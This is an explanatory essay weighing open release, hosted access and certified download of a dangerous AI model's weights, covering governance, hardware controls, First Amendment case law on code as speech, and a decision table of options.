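Some people who ask for weights only need fewer refusals. Hugging Face might not have needed an open model after the July attack if it had already had approval for one of the hosted programmes with reduced safeguards. This supports approving defenders for hosted access before an emergency rather than giving all of them the weights.

Others want privacy, which a host may soon be able to offer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, says it can now process customers' data without being able to read it. Cohere plans to publish the service's software so that auditors can check this. If Cohere is right, sensitive data alone is a weaker reason to download a model. But a host that can't read requests can't check them for misuse unless it runs its filters inside the protected area where the data is processed.

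Research on the model itself is harder through a hosted service. Researchers may want to record and alter the signals that pass between layers, test whether fine-tuning can remove the safeguards, or find out how quantisation changes dangerous abilities. Some of the open problems Casper and colleagues identify in training and evaluating open-weight models need this kind of access to the model. A host could run a researcher's program beside the model and return only the results. But the host would have to check that the program did not smuggle out the weights, and a researcher investigating the developer's mistakes might not want the developer to see the program.

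Work on isolated machines always needs a copy, though the copy can be encrypted.

Certified download can work if 20 laboratories have such needs, but with 20,000 a leak would be almost certain, so the realistic choice would be between hosted access and open release. Open release also helps people who would never have applied, such as a student who downloads a model out of curiosity and discovers a better safeguard, so a certifier can't measure its full benefit by counting applications.

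### Who gets to decide?

With hosted access, one company can change the model, refuse a customer or withdraw the service from everyone, and a government can pressure that company. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic, the only major AI laboratory not to sign the July letter, had made the same case in June, when the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5.

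Certified download spreads power a little further than hosted access does. The certifier decides who receives the hacking model, but once a laboratory has an ordinary copy, nobody can switch it off or read the questions the laboratory asks it. Even if the certifier is fair, people without a copy will still depend on those who have one.

With secure hardware, whoever runs the key service regains control and could disable all 200 copies at once. Gomes supports hardware controls but acknowledges that governments could use them to watch legitimate research, block competitors or deny people computing power for political reasons. To prevent this, Gomes proposes requiring several parties to agree before anyone activates a control, letting outsiders audit a permanent record of every decision, and having the rules expire unless lawmakers renew them. For the hacking model, shutting down a laboratory's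 copy could require approval from both the developer and the certifier.

Open release lets people download the components without a gatekeeper's approval, which is its strongest advantage for anyone who distrusts both companies and governments. It also exposes hospitals and other organisations that attackers might target to extra risk they never agreed to.

### Could the US government require certification?

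The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits the US government but not private companies, so a developer can choose who receives its weights. A constitutional question would arise if the government banned developers from publishing weights or required them to get a licence first.

American courts considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software, including by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

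That protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from publishing a program for decrypting DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech, but found that the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

A government that wanted to restrict weights would probably rely on *Corley*, because hardly anyone reads weights to learn what a developer thinks, and the danger comes from running them. Opponents could reply that researchers do study weights and publish what they find. No American appeals court appears to have decided the question.

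If the courts followed *Corley*, a restriction would still have to serve an important purpose and avoid limiting much more speech than necessary. A rule covering models that fail published safety tests, with quick decisions and a right to go to court, would be more likely to be upheld than a general ban on open weights.

It would also be easier to defend before an equivalent became public. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Gomes concludes from the encryption dispute that controls work better on physical goods than on files people can copy.

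### What evidence should change people's minds?

Both sides of the July dispute say they want decisions based on evidence, but they disagree about when the evidence should be available. The open letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants developers to test capable models before releasing them. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable if people can repair the damage, as with many software flaws. But if the danger is a virus that could cause a pandemic, waiting might mean millions of deaths.

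Supporters of open release should become more cautious if controlled trials show that beginners can do serious damage with a model's weights but not with anything already public. They should also reconsider if, after several releases, attackers exploit new flaws faster than defenders fix them. The opposite results should make supporters of restriction more willing to publish.

The case for downloads would be stronger if laboratories held restricted weights for several years without a leak, though it is hard to prove that nobody has secretly copied a file. A better test would be to pay independent experts to try to extract the weights from secure hardware, with the machine in their own workshop for several months. If they failed, encrypted copies would become much more attractive. Frequent unauthorised use or large-scale distillation of hosted models would also weaken the case for hosting.

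Certified download would lose much of its appeal if hosts let outside researchers examine a model's internals privately, or if the lag behind closed models fell to a few weeks. A certifier could use its application to ask each laboratory exactly what it can't do through a hosted service. If only 15 of the 200 laboratories have a good answer, the other 185 don't need a copy.

The table assumes that the assessors have already tested the component.

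| Situation | Best option | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An equally capable model is already public and needs no better hardware | Open release | A restriction would burden honest users and stop almost nobody |
| Defenders need fewer refusals but have an internet connection | Hosted access for vetted users | The developer can monitor use and withdraw access |
| Users have sensitive data but don't need the weights | Hosted access on secure hardware | The host can't read the data, but filters must run inside the protected area |
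| A few dozen laboratories work on isolated machines, and a leak would be serious but tolerable | Certified download of encrypted, watermarked weights | Permission can expire, and a trace is still possible if the encryption fails |
| A few researchers need to examine or alter the weights freely | Certified download of ordinary watermarked weights | Approved software would restrict the research too much |
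| Thousands of people need a dangerous model | Hosted access | With so many copies, a leak would be almost certain |
| A single leak would be intolerable | No downloads; supervised use on a secure server, if any | Neither vetting nor a watermark can undo a leak |
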